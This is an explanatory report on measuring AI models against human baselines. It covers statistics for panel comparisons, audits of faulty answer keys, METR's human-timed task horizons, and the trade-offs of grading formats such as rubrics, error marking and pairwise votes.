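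The counts in *HumanVQA* show how much this can matter with real people. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate model, missed about 62 of the 960 questions. In the easiest viewing condition, the majority of participants got 28 of these right and missed the other 34. The majority also missed between 32 and 71 questions that the model got right. Overall, the majority was right on 89% to 93% of questions, compared with 81% for the average participant. Six models beat the average participant, but only Gemini-3.8-Flash beat the majority. However, *HumanVQA* counted ties as correct, and counting them as wrong would lower the majority's score by 3.5 points and bring the next three models roughly level with it.

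A panel's vote is also harder to beat than one person's answer, so it is fairer to compare the vote with the majority answer from several runs of the model.

All of these scores need an interval. If five participants score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%, their mean is 70% with a 95% interval of about 60% to 80%, which includes the model's 78%. With fifty participants and the same spread, the interval would be about 68% to 72%. These intervals account for chance in which people took part, but not in which questions they got. *HumanVQA* estimated both effects by redrawing the participants at random 1,000 times and recalculating accuracy, then doing the same with the questions. The two sets of intervals were nearly identical.

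The model's score is uncertain too. A score of 78% on 100 questions has an interval of roughly 70% to 86%. Since people and the model answer the same questions, the evaluator can calculate the difference between their scores on each question and put an interval around the average difference. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a hard set of questions tends to lower both scores.

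### Finding faulty items and answer keys

When specialists agree with each other but not with the answer key, the chance that the key is wrong depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one key in ten is wrong, each question has five options, and specialists are right 80% of the time. Three specialists independently choose the same answer, which differs from the key. The chance that the key is wrong is about 99% if specialists' mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, and 88% if everyone who makes a mistake chooses the same tempting option. Agreement among non-specialists is much weaker evidence, because they may share a misconception. If specialists also disagree with each other, the question may be ambiguous or too hard.

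GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, tested each question on specialists in the subject and on skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The specialists' answers were a check on the answer key, while the outsiders' failures showed that a question needed expertise. The stricter Diamond subset keeps questions on which the specialists supported the key and most of the outsiders failed. The specialists' scores are a poor baseline for Diamond because their agreement helped decide which questions to keep. Romero and colleagues put the average for experts in the relevant field at about 70%.

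Humanity's Last Exam checked its questions less thoroughly. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it, and about 13,000 questions passed this test in more than 70,000 logged attempts. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. Reviewers with graduate degrees then selected the best questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

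In 2025 the research company FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using an AI literature-search agent and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

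The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which built the benchmark, reported lower figures. They had students from leading US universities solve 200 questions in full. The organisers, auditors and question authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After removing or revising questions with similar problems, the organisers repeated the audit on another 200 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

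Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements. A lone reviewer can reject a sound question by overlooking a decades-old paper, and the builders found several cases in which one reviewer knew of crucial evidence the others had missed. But the builders stood to benefit from a low error rate, and an author who joins the discussion may talk auditors out of valid objections.

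Since then, the builders have paid people to report errors, removed questions that were easy to answer by searching the web, and announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. Zhai and colleagues made the most extensive corrections, with two teams of experts independently proposing repairs to each faulty question they thought fixable and another group choosing or combining them. One repaired question asked how often a language model would accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself, under a standard method for speeding up text generation. The original key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences in the hardware, and the corrected key gives exactly 1, as the theory requires.

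Some of Zhai and colleagues' corrections changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores. On text questions where they changed the wording or the key, Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 points, compared with 7.8 points on all text questions. Dividing 7.8 by 30 suggests that about 26% of the text questions had a fault that could affect scores. That is well above the builders' 15.4%, but it includes badly worded questions as well as wrong keys. Some of the gains may also come from how the questions were selected, because Zhai and colleagues found suspect questions partly through models' answers. None of the seven models in their results table overtook another after the corrections, so wrong keys distorted the absolute scores more than the ranking. This matters for comparisons with people, which depend on absolute scores.

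When a question is a matter of judgement, disagreeing with the answer key is not necessarily a mistake. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 online participants a sample of questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as morality, humour and social situations. Participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on a task about whether remarks are supportive, which is worse than guessing. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. They answered with sliders instead of choosing an option, which may explain some of the disagreement. No specialist can settle whether a remark is supportive, and Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full distribution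 of human answers on such questions.

Models can help check an answer key with little effort before people do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reviewed every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found that the key gave the wrong answer for two of 25 questions in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, needed an image or referred to another question. This check misses an error in the key when more than one model gives the same wrong answer, which is one reason to collect human answers as well.

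Another drawback of reviewing only the questions that a model got wrong is that corrections can raise its score but never lower it. The evaluator should also review a random sample of the questions the model got right, and ask reviewers to solve each question before they see the key or the model's answer. After correcting a key, the evaluator has to rescore the participants too. Otherwise the model gets credit for correct answers that still count as mistakes when people give them.

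## Measuring task length by human working time

Scores on two benchmarks have no common unit, so 60% on one may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. Benchmarks also tend to become too easy for new models within a few years, which makes it hard to compare different generations. Human working time is a unit that applies to many kinds of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare GPT-2, a 2019 model with a time horizon of two seconds, with o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

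To find a model's time horizon, they fitted a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a task takes people, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model would complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. This example is fairly realistic, since the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

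The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model with a 2-hour horizon does not usually work for two hours. According to METR, AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The formula treats each human time as exact, although it may come from two or three people, or from a guess.

### How METR times people

The largest of METR's task sets is HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. The human times came from this procedure:

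1. METR hired professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average.
2. They worked in the same computing environment as the models.
3. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating.
4. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants.
5. The researchers discarded failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools.
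6. They took the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's length.
7. For 21 tasks without usable times, they estimated the length, using evidence such as staff test runs and times for similar tasks.

The researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 62%. The paper also gives a total of 558 attempts, which includes a second task set, RE-Bench.

The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. For times of 2, 3 and 6 hours, it is 3.3 hours, compared with an ordinary mean of 3.7. If the slowest person had taken 30 hours, the geometric mean would rise to 5.6 hours and the ordinary mean to 11.7. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times vary by multiples, with a few very long ones, and because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean.

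This procedure doesn't suit very short tasks, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. For 66 single-step tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, METR's own staff used a web page that timed only how long they took to read and answer each question.

The seven RE-Bench tasks are open-ended machine-learning problems. Participants had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours became the pass mark for models. Every full-length attempt counts, however poor the result. The drawback is that the evaluator sets the task's length in advance, and the participants' skill affects only the pass mark. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

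### Failed attempts

Discarding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who fail are often those who would have needed the most time. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 6 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.3 hours. But the other two would have needed more than 8 hours, so the median of all five times is 6 hours, nearly twice as long.

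Survival analysis, which uses statistical methods for durations that include unfinished cases, gives almost the same answer. A log-normal distribution (where the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve) fitted to all five attempts has a median of 5.9 hours.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Since long tasks largely determine the horizons of the strongest models, their estimates of both those horizons and the pace of improvement may be too low.

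They still left failures out, because many had causes that would not affect a model. Some participants lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more.

An attempt that someone abandons early provides little information about a task's length. If the two people in the example had left after one hour, before anyone finished, survival analysis would use only the other three times to estimate the median, which would be 3 hours. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. A person who submits one after two hours believes the work is done. Counting the attempt as "more than two hours" assumes that they would eventually have found the right answer.

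In his November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A 10-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, using the same method as for models. The result was about 1.5 hours, well below the roughly eight hours one might expect given that METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think the pay scheme made the result artificially low. A claim that a model has overtaken "the human time horizon" would therefore mean very little.

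An evaluator can keep both options available by recording how long each failed attempt lasted and whether the person gave up, ran out of time or submitted a wrong answer. Readers also need the success rate for each task, since a time based on three successes in three attempts is much more trustworthy than one based on three successes in ten.

### Incentives, idle time and missing context

Weak incentives are most harmful on long tasks. Suppose a participant earns the same hourly wage on every task and is three hours into a difficult one. Five more hours of work would bring a 30% chance of a $300 bonus, worth $18 an hour on average. A new one-hour task offers an 80% chance of a $50 bonus, worth $40 an hour. The participant would earn more on average by giving up and switching, even if they could have finished. The evaluator can make the bonus grow with the length of the task, or assign one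 long task at a time so that participants have no better-paid task to switch to. A bonus for beating other participants does little to motivate people who expect to be slow.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as working time. Someone might write code for three hours, wait four hours for it to run and check the results for one hour. That is eight hours of elapsed time but four of active work. Active time is the better measure of how much labour a task needs, while elapsed time is the better measure of how soon the result is ready. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a program with the help of an AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The ratio might have been different if measured in elapsed time,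 which would include waiting for the program and the AI.

Even active time includes work that has little to do with a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This may be one reason human time barely predicted how difficult tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were for models in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, though neither paper tested the idea.

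Missing context can make a much larger difference. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The maintainers fixed three issues in 5 minutes each, while contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

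The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A maintainer took under five minutes on one issue, which only required adding simple comments to ten files, but the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. Four issues from a single project are weak evidence, but they support METR's advice to think of a 2-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. When work depends this heavily on background knowledge, a task that takes a newcomer 8 hours might take a maintainer 30 to 90 minutes. The gap should be smaller on METR's main tasks, which are designed to need little context.

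### Estimated and measured times

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But the number of these long tasks with measured human times fell from six to five, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the other 26 rely on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite rely on estimates, so estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

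In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) measured the accuracy of timed attempts and of estimates. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, which METR took to be the geometric mean of the successful times. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. For a task estimated at 16 hours, a range of 4 to 64 hours is therefore reasonable.

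One timed attempt is only slightly more accurate than an estimate, but averaging several attempts reduces the error. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length 80% of the time, if the errors are independent. The estimates may also be less accurate than this comparison suggests, because METR could check them only on tasks that someone had completed and uses them mostly for tasks that no one has completed.

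Estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Engineers estimated the working time for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too low for the easiest issues, which took METR's contractors longer. The underestimates may partly explain why time horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks.

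For example, suppose a weak model has a true horizon of 10 minutes and a model released 15 months later has one of 80 minutes. That is three doublings, or one every five months. If the estimates for short tasks are a quarter of the true values, the weak model's horizon appears to be 2.5 minutes, and the same progress looks like five doublings, or one every three months.

### How much the results depend on human times

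Random errors in the task lengths inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks measured as longest tend to have times that are too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, the correction lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% possible. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

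Counting failures therefore raises the horizons, while correcting for random error lowers the longest ones. If a 36% reduction and an increase of 28% to 47% could simply be multiplied, a 12-hour horizon would become about 10 or 11 hours. But METR's correction excludes failed attempts, and the two effects may interact, so this calculation shows only that the published figure could be too high or too low.

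Doubling times are more stable, and changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Replacing some of the tasks had a larger effect. With METR's January 2026 suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

METR also regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of errors in the human times and the choice of curve. The curve can still produce odd results. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

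Nguyen and Fithian accepted the human times and examined the curve METR fits to them. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let it rise at different rates on different parts of the scale. Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

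They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those tested so far. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. They cite a METR study in which human time was only weakly related to models' success at understanding videos.

### Timing week-long tasks

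METR's suite contained no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that the suite's measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer.

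Measuring such tasks properly would be very expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take a 40-hour week, and 40% of participants succeed. Each task then needs 7.5 attempts on average. If people who fail also spend the whole week, the total is 9,000 hours. Paying participants $150 an hour would cost $1.35 million. By comparison, the more than 800 attempts in Kwa and colleagues' study took 2,529 hours.

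Timing the parts of a task separately doesn't help much, because METR chooses long tasks that people cannot easily split into independent parts. A cheaper option is to have one or two people attempt each task and use survival analysis, so that a week of work that doesn't finish the task still counts as evidence that it takes more than 40 hours. Because the choice of tasks matters so much, an evaluator with a fixed budget will often learn more by timing many tasks once or twice than by timing a few tasks many times.

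*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using AI models' results to infer how long tasks take humans. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. An evaluator can then apply the conversion to a new benchmark without timing anyone. *BRIDGE* reports that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and it reproduces METR's exponential trend.

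The method is useful for filling gaps within the range that people have already covered. However, Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so small differences in difficulty there would become large differences in time. Few week-long tasks have measured times to check the conversion against. The method would also overestimate the length of tasks that are hard for models but easy for people. For example, a maintainer finished the issue about adding comments to ten files in five minutes, but it would look like a very long task because every model failed it.

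## Designing the grading task: format, instructions and training

Suppose a model explains to a twelve-year-old why ice floats: "Ice floats because it is less dense than water. When water freezes, its molecules lock into a pattern with more space between them, so the same water takes up more room. That is why a full bottle can burst in the freezer. All liquids do this." The explanation is good until the last sentence, which is false because most liquids shrink as they freeze. The grading format affects how much of this the evaluator learns.

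| Format | Grade for this answer | What the evaluator does not learn | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail, if one false statement is enough to fail | How close the answer came to passing | Lowest | One clear standard decides whether an output is usable |
| Five-point scale | 4 | Which fault cost the point | Low | The evaluator needs a rough picture of many outputs |
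| Pairwise comparison | Better than an answer that credits trapped air | Whether either answer is good enough | Two outputs to read for each grade | Outputs are close in quality, or nobody can define an absolute standard |
| Rubric with points | 3 out of 4 | The value of anything the rubric leaves out | Expensive to write, moderate to apply | Experts can list in advance what a good answer contains |
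| Error marking | One major error, in the last sentence | How good the rest of the answer is | Usually high for each output | The evaluator needs to know where the errors are and how serious |

### What each format leaves out

Pass/fail grading doesn't record differences among passing answers or among failing ones. If one model's answers all barely pass and another's are all excellent, both models score 100%. Two graders who notice the same things in the ice answer can also disagree about whether it passes, if one fails any answer containing a false statement and the other passes any answer a child could learn from.

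A five-point scale preserves more of the differences between answers, but graders may not agree on what a 4 means. Averaging the grades also treats every step on the scale as equal in size. One answer graded 5 and another graded 1 have the same mean as two answers graded 3, so the mean is a poor summary if a 1 stands for dangerous medical advice. Publishing how many answers got each grade avoids this problem.

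Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, weigh thumbs-up ratings against pairwise comparisons. Ratings can be cheaper and quickly separate good outputs from bad ones, while comparisons are better at ordering outputs of similar quality. But many comparisons are uninformative at first. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs, and learning which of the two worst is better does not help identify the best. Goldberger and Rudi therefore start with ratings and shift towards comparisons among the leading candidates. They support this approach with mathematical analysis and simulation. Because the method is meant for finding the best few, it would be less suitable for measuring how bad the weakest model is.

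A rubric's total score may not show which criterion an answer failed. The ice answer gets 3 out of 4 because it contains a falsehood, but an accurate answer full of difficult words would also get 3. The evaluator should keep the verdict on each criterion along with the total.

Error marking favours answers that say little. "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" contains no errors, so it would score higher than a fuller explanation that contains an error, unless graders also mark what is missing.

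### Blinded comparison in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues used pairwise comparison for GDPval because the work was too complex to grade automatically and because experts also care about structure, style and formatting. Graders, who all worked in the relevant occupation, received the original request with its reference files (up to 17) and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The published win rates compare each model's work with a human expert's.

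Three graders judged each of a model's three runs on each of the 220 tasks, giving nine comparisons per model per task. The repeated runs show how much a model's work varies. Each comparison took more than an hour, which is long for one preference but reasonable for tasks that take an expert about seven hours. A grader who spent five minutes could judge little beyond the formatting.

Graders also had to justify their choices in detail, which provided some of the information that a preference alone leaves out. Developers can act on these reasons far more easily than on a win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues found from the justifications that Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

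An advantage of the format is that the score has no ceiling. Once models regularly beat the human work, the evaluator can use a strong model's output as the new baseline. A disadvantage is that a win rate doesn't measure how much of the work a client would accept. For example, if the human and the model both make a serious mistake in a tax return, one of them still wins.

### Physician-written rubrics in HealthBench

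HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it has 48,562 unique criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes, each entry in a rubric consists of a criterion, a number of points and a verdict on whether the response met it. The points can be negative. A response's score is

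$$\frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

Negative points let a serious fault outweigh several merits. Suppose the ice rubric deducts 2 points for a false statement instead of awarding 1 point for containing none. The answer above then earns 3 points for its merits and loses 2, so its score falls from 75% to 33%. The evaluator has to decide how large the penalty should be, because no statistical method can determine it.

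HealthBench's rubrics are specific to each conversation. This lets a physician require, for example, that the model ask about a particular symptom, but the rubrics are expensive to write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls the cost of expert authorship severe. Language models can draft criteria far more cheaply, but the survey cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made automated graders about 27% more accurate.

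Graders may apply a criterion differently even when an expert wrote it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that graders interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on their overall impression. For example, "Explains the science well" is vague. "States that water expands as it freezes" leaves much less room for interpretation, but a good explanation that doesn't mention this fact would get no credit under it.

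The successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, partly because they were difficult for its own models at the time. Responses that cover more can meet more criteria, so the benchmark also has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses.

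*MDIA* reports that answers written by physicians scored only 43.7% on the new benchmark. A full score requires everything that several colleagues thought worth including, and a busy clinician might reasonably leave much of it out, so the result doesn't mean that physicians get more than half of these cases wrong. The physicians' score is still a useful reference point because it shows that a model scoring 50% is not half as good as a doctor.

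Another way to make a rubric score easier to interpret is to set a minimum. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10, a threshold physicians helped to set. This stops a model from collecting credit for many answers that are too thin to use, but it also gives an answer that meets nine criteria the same score as an empty one.

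### Marking errors in translation

WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a competition in which people grade translations from many systems. It began in 2006 with scores for accuracy and fluency, switched to rankings in 2008 because ranking was easier and more consistent, and switched to scores from 0 to 100 in 2017.

Graders using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) record what is wrong with a translation, which a score alone does not show. They mark each error, label it as major or minor, and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied MQM to machine translation on a large scale.

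*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce two drawbacks of MQM. MQM needs specially trained graders and can cost up to about ten times as much per passage as a simple score. Its formula also penalises length. A passage with two major errors gets −10, and the same passage printed twice gets −20, although the translation is no worse.

Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), has graders mark major and minor errors without categorizing them, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. Graders use a special tag for missing text. To test ESA, they had people grade English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator, giving 78 pairs to rank. ESA and a new round of MQM each agreed with the official MQM grades on the order of 74 pairs. Scores calculated from the ESA error marks alone did worse than the graders' own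 scores, so the marks seem to help mainly by making graders look closely before they score.

The number of errors found depends heavily on who marks them. In the same experiment, one group of ESA graders marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00, while the graders in the official MQM round had marked 3.37. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA graders with highly skilled translators and found that the graders had covered only 21% of the errors the translators marked. Graders also disagree about where an error is. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the passages different people marked overlapped by at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Error counts from different studies are therefore not comparable, even if the studies used the same instructions.

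*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs, 14 graded with ESA and two with MQM. Professional translators worked in tasks of about an hour, and every passage graded with ESA received two grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for 14 pairs, while human translations were in that group for only six of the 15 pairs that included them. One system came first on the automatic scores for every language pair except one but did considerably worse with human graders, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar automatic scores.

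Literary texts got the highest scores, which may reveal a weakness of error marking. The organisers suggest that a translation can be free of technical errors without capturing the author's voice. The literary scores may also be higher because the organisers selected the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty, but not the literary texts.

For the 2026 shared task, WMT (2026) announced a version called contrastive ESA, in which graders see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on English-to-Japanese translations from ten sources, one of them human. Showing three translations at once cut the average time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, since the grader reads the original only once. The average difference between two graders' scores fell from 20 points to 17. With four translations, both figures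 were slightly higher than with three.

*In the Blind* (2026) analyses the human grades released for WMT26. Six of the strongest systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between about 80 and 84 points on the passages the paper compares. In contrastive ESA, a score of 80 is at the top of the band for translations that need light proofreading.

In the same data, which kind of translation scores better depends on the weights for major and minor errors. Translations that people wrote from scratch had 1.22 errors per passage, 0.30 of them major. Machine translations that people had corrected had fewer errors, 0.81, but slightly more major ones, 0.36. If a major error counts for 5 points and a minor one for 1, the average penalty is 2.42 for translations from scratch and 2.25 for corrected ones. If a major error counts for 10, the penalties are 3.92 and 4.05, and the order reverses.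 The two sets cover partly different passages, so the figures can't settle which method is better, but they are a good reason to publish major and minor error counts separately.

### Public voting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lets anyone on the web act as a grader. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous models. They can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names after the vote, and a vote does not count if a model's identity was revealed during the conversation.

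When visitors to a website ask questions and vote between models' answers, the evaluator gets a constant supply of new questions that people actually wanted to ask, and doesn't have to recruit or train anyone. But the evaluator can't control who votes, what they ask or how carefully they read. Visitors tend to ask questions because they don't know the answer, so style and length can sway which answer they prefer. Different models also face different questions and opponents, so the site has to fit a statistical model to the votes to rank the models.

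Evaluators can keep the voting format and add some of the control it lacks. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. They wrote or selected the sentences themselves and recruited over 1,900 native speakers. Candidates had to tell a clean recording from a degraded one, then justify their choices using the study's criteria. Those who passed received training before they began grading.

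Listeners in this study cast an overall vote on the recordings before seeing six detailed questions about matters such as pronunciation and background noise. They could not change their overall vote afterwards. Anand and colleagues wanted to capture an immediate reaction and stop listeners from reasoning their way to a different preference. But someone who has just chosen recording B may rate B higher on everything to be consistent. The detailed ratings predicted the overall vote 86% of the time, which could mean that they explain the preference or that they follow from it.

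In ESA, graders do the opposite, marking errors before they give an overall score. This order suits judgments of accuracy, because a grader who has not yet looked for errors has a poor basis for a score. For a question such as which voice is more pleasant, a grader's first reaction is closer to what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Blinding, order and ties

Graders who know that an output comes from a famous model, or from a person, may be influenced by the source's reputation, so evaluators remove names and other labels. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, and they warn that graders may still have been able to tell the models apart. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

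Deleting a model's name from its output doesn't change the quality, but rewriting all the outputs in one style would remove some of what graders are supposed to judge. It is better to measure how well graders can identify the source by asking them, after all the grading is done, to guess which output in each pair came from the human. In 100 independent pairs, random guessing gives about 50 correct answers, so 65 would be strong evidence that graders can often tell. It would not prove that this influenced their grades. Graders may also have guessed from the quality of the work, in which case better blinding would make no difference to their guesses.

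The order of the outputs can matter too. Suppose graders choose the output on the left in 56% of pairs that are equal in quality. A model that always appears on the left then seems to beat an equally good competitor by 12 percentage points. With random order, each model gets the advantage about equally often, and the effect cancels out on average. The evaluator should save the order shown for each pair to measure how large the effect was.

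When graders see several outputs at once, the other outputs can influence the grade each one gets. Zouhar and colleagues found that position on the screen had hardly any effect, but a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was beside it. Random grouping spreads this effect over all the systems. The organisers of WMT, however, planned to show weaker systems less and less often as grading went on, so the strongest systems would increasingly be shown beside each other. Even a half-point effect could matter there, because some of the differences between the leading systems are also small.

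The treatment of ties can change the headline. Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with human work, ties 12 and loses 48.

| Treatment of ties | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Wins and ties together | 52% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 46% |
| Ties left out | 45% |

When ties count as wins, a model can be "as good as or better than people" in most cases while losing more often than it wins. Patwardhan and colleagues counted ties this way when they reported that 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work was as good as or better than the human work. Counting each tie as half a win would give a lower figure. Readers need the numbers of wins, ties and losses to compare studies.

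Some evaluators don't allow ties. This gives a decision on every pair, but when two outputs are equally good, a forced choice depends on chance or on some trivial feature. If ties are allowed, graders can use them to avoid a difficult decision. Splitting the tie option into "both good" and "both bad", as Anand and colleagues did, shows whether the tied outputs are usable.

### Reference answers and time to check claims

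A reference answer helps graders who could not have solved the problem themselves, and makes grading faster. But graders may look for similarity to the reference and mark down a correct answer that takes another approach. *Experts, Errors, and Context* mentions that researchers raised this concern about translation in 2018. It has become more serious as models have improved. Human translations were in the leading group for only six of 15 language pairs in 2025, so a grader who uses one as the standard may be judging a translation against a worse one. WMT planned to do without a human reference for many language pairs in 2026.

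Graders can still compare a translation with the original text. For spoken material in the 2025 task, ESA graders watched the original video, while the systems could work from an automatic transcript that might contain mistakes. A faithful translation of a faulty transcript could therefore lose points, which is appropriate if the aim is to test whether a viewer would get the correct information. For other kinds of answers, the evaluator can have graders record their own verdict before seeing the reference and then explain any change.

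A grade for accuracy means little if graders had no time to check anything. If an answer makes ten factual claims and each takes three minutes to verify, checking them all takes half an hour. A grader with five minutes can check one or two and will have to judge the rest by whether they sound right. If half an hour per answer is too long, graders could check three claims chosen at random in each answer, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate across many answers. Graders should also note their sources so that someone else can repeat the check.

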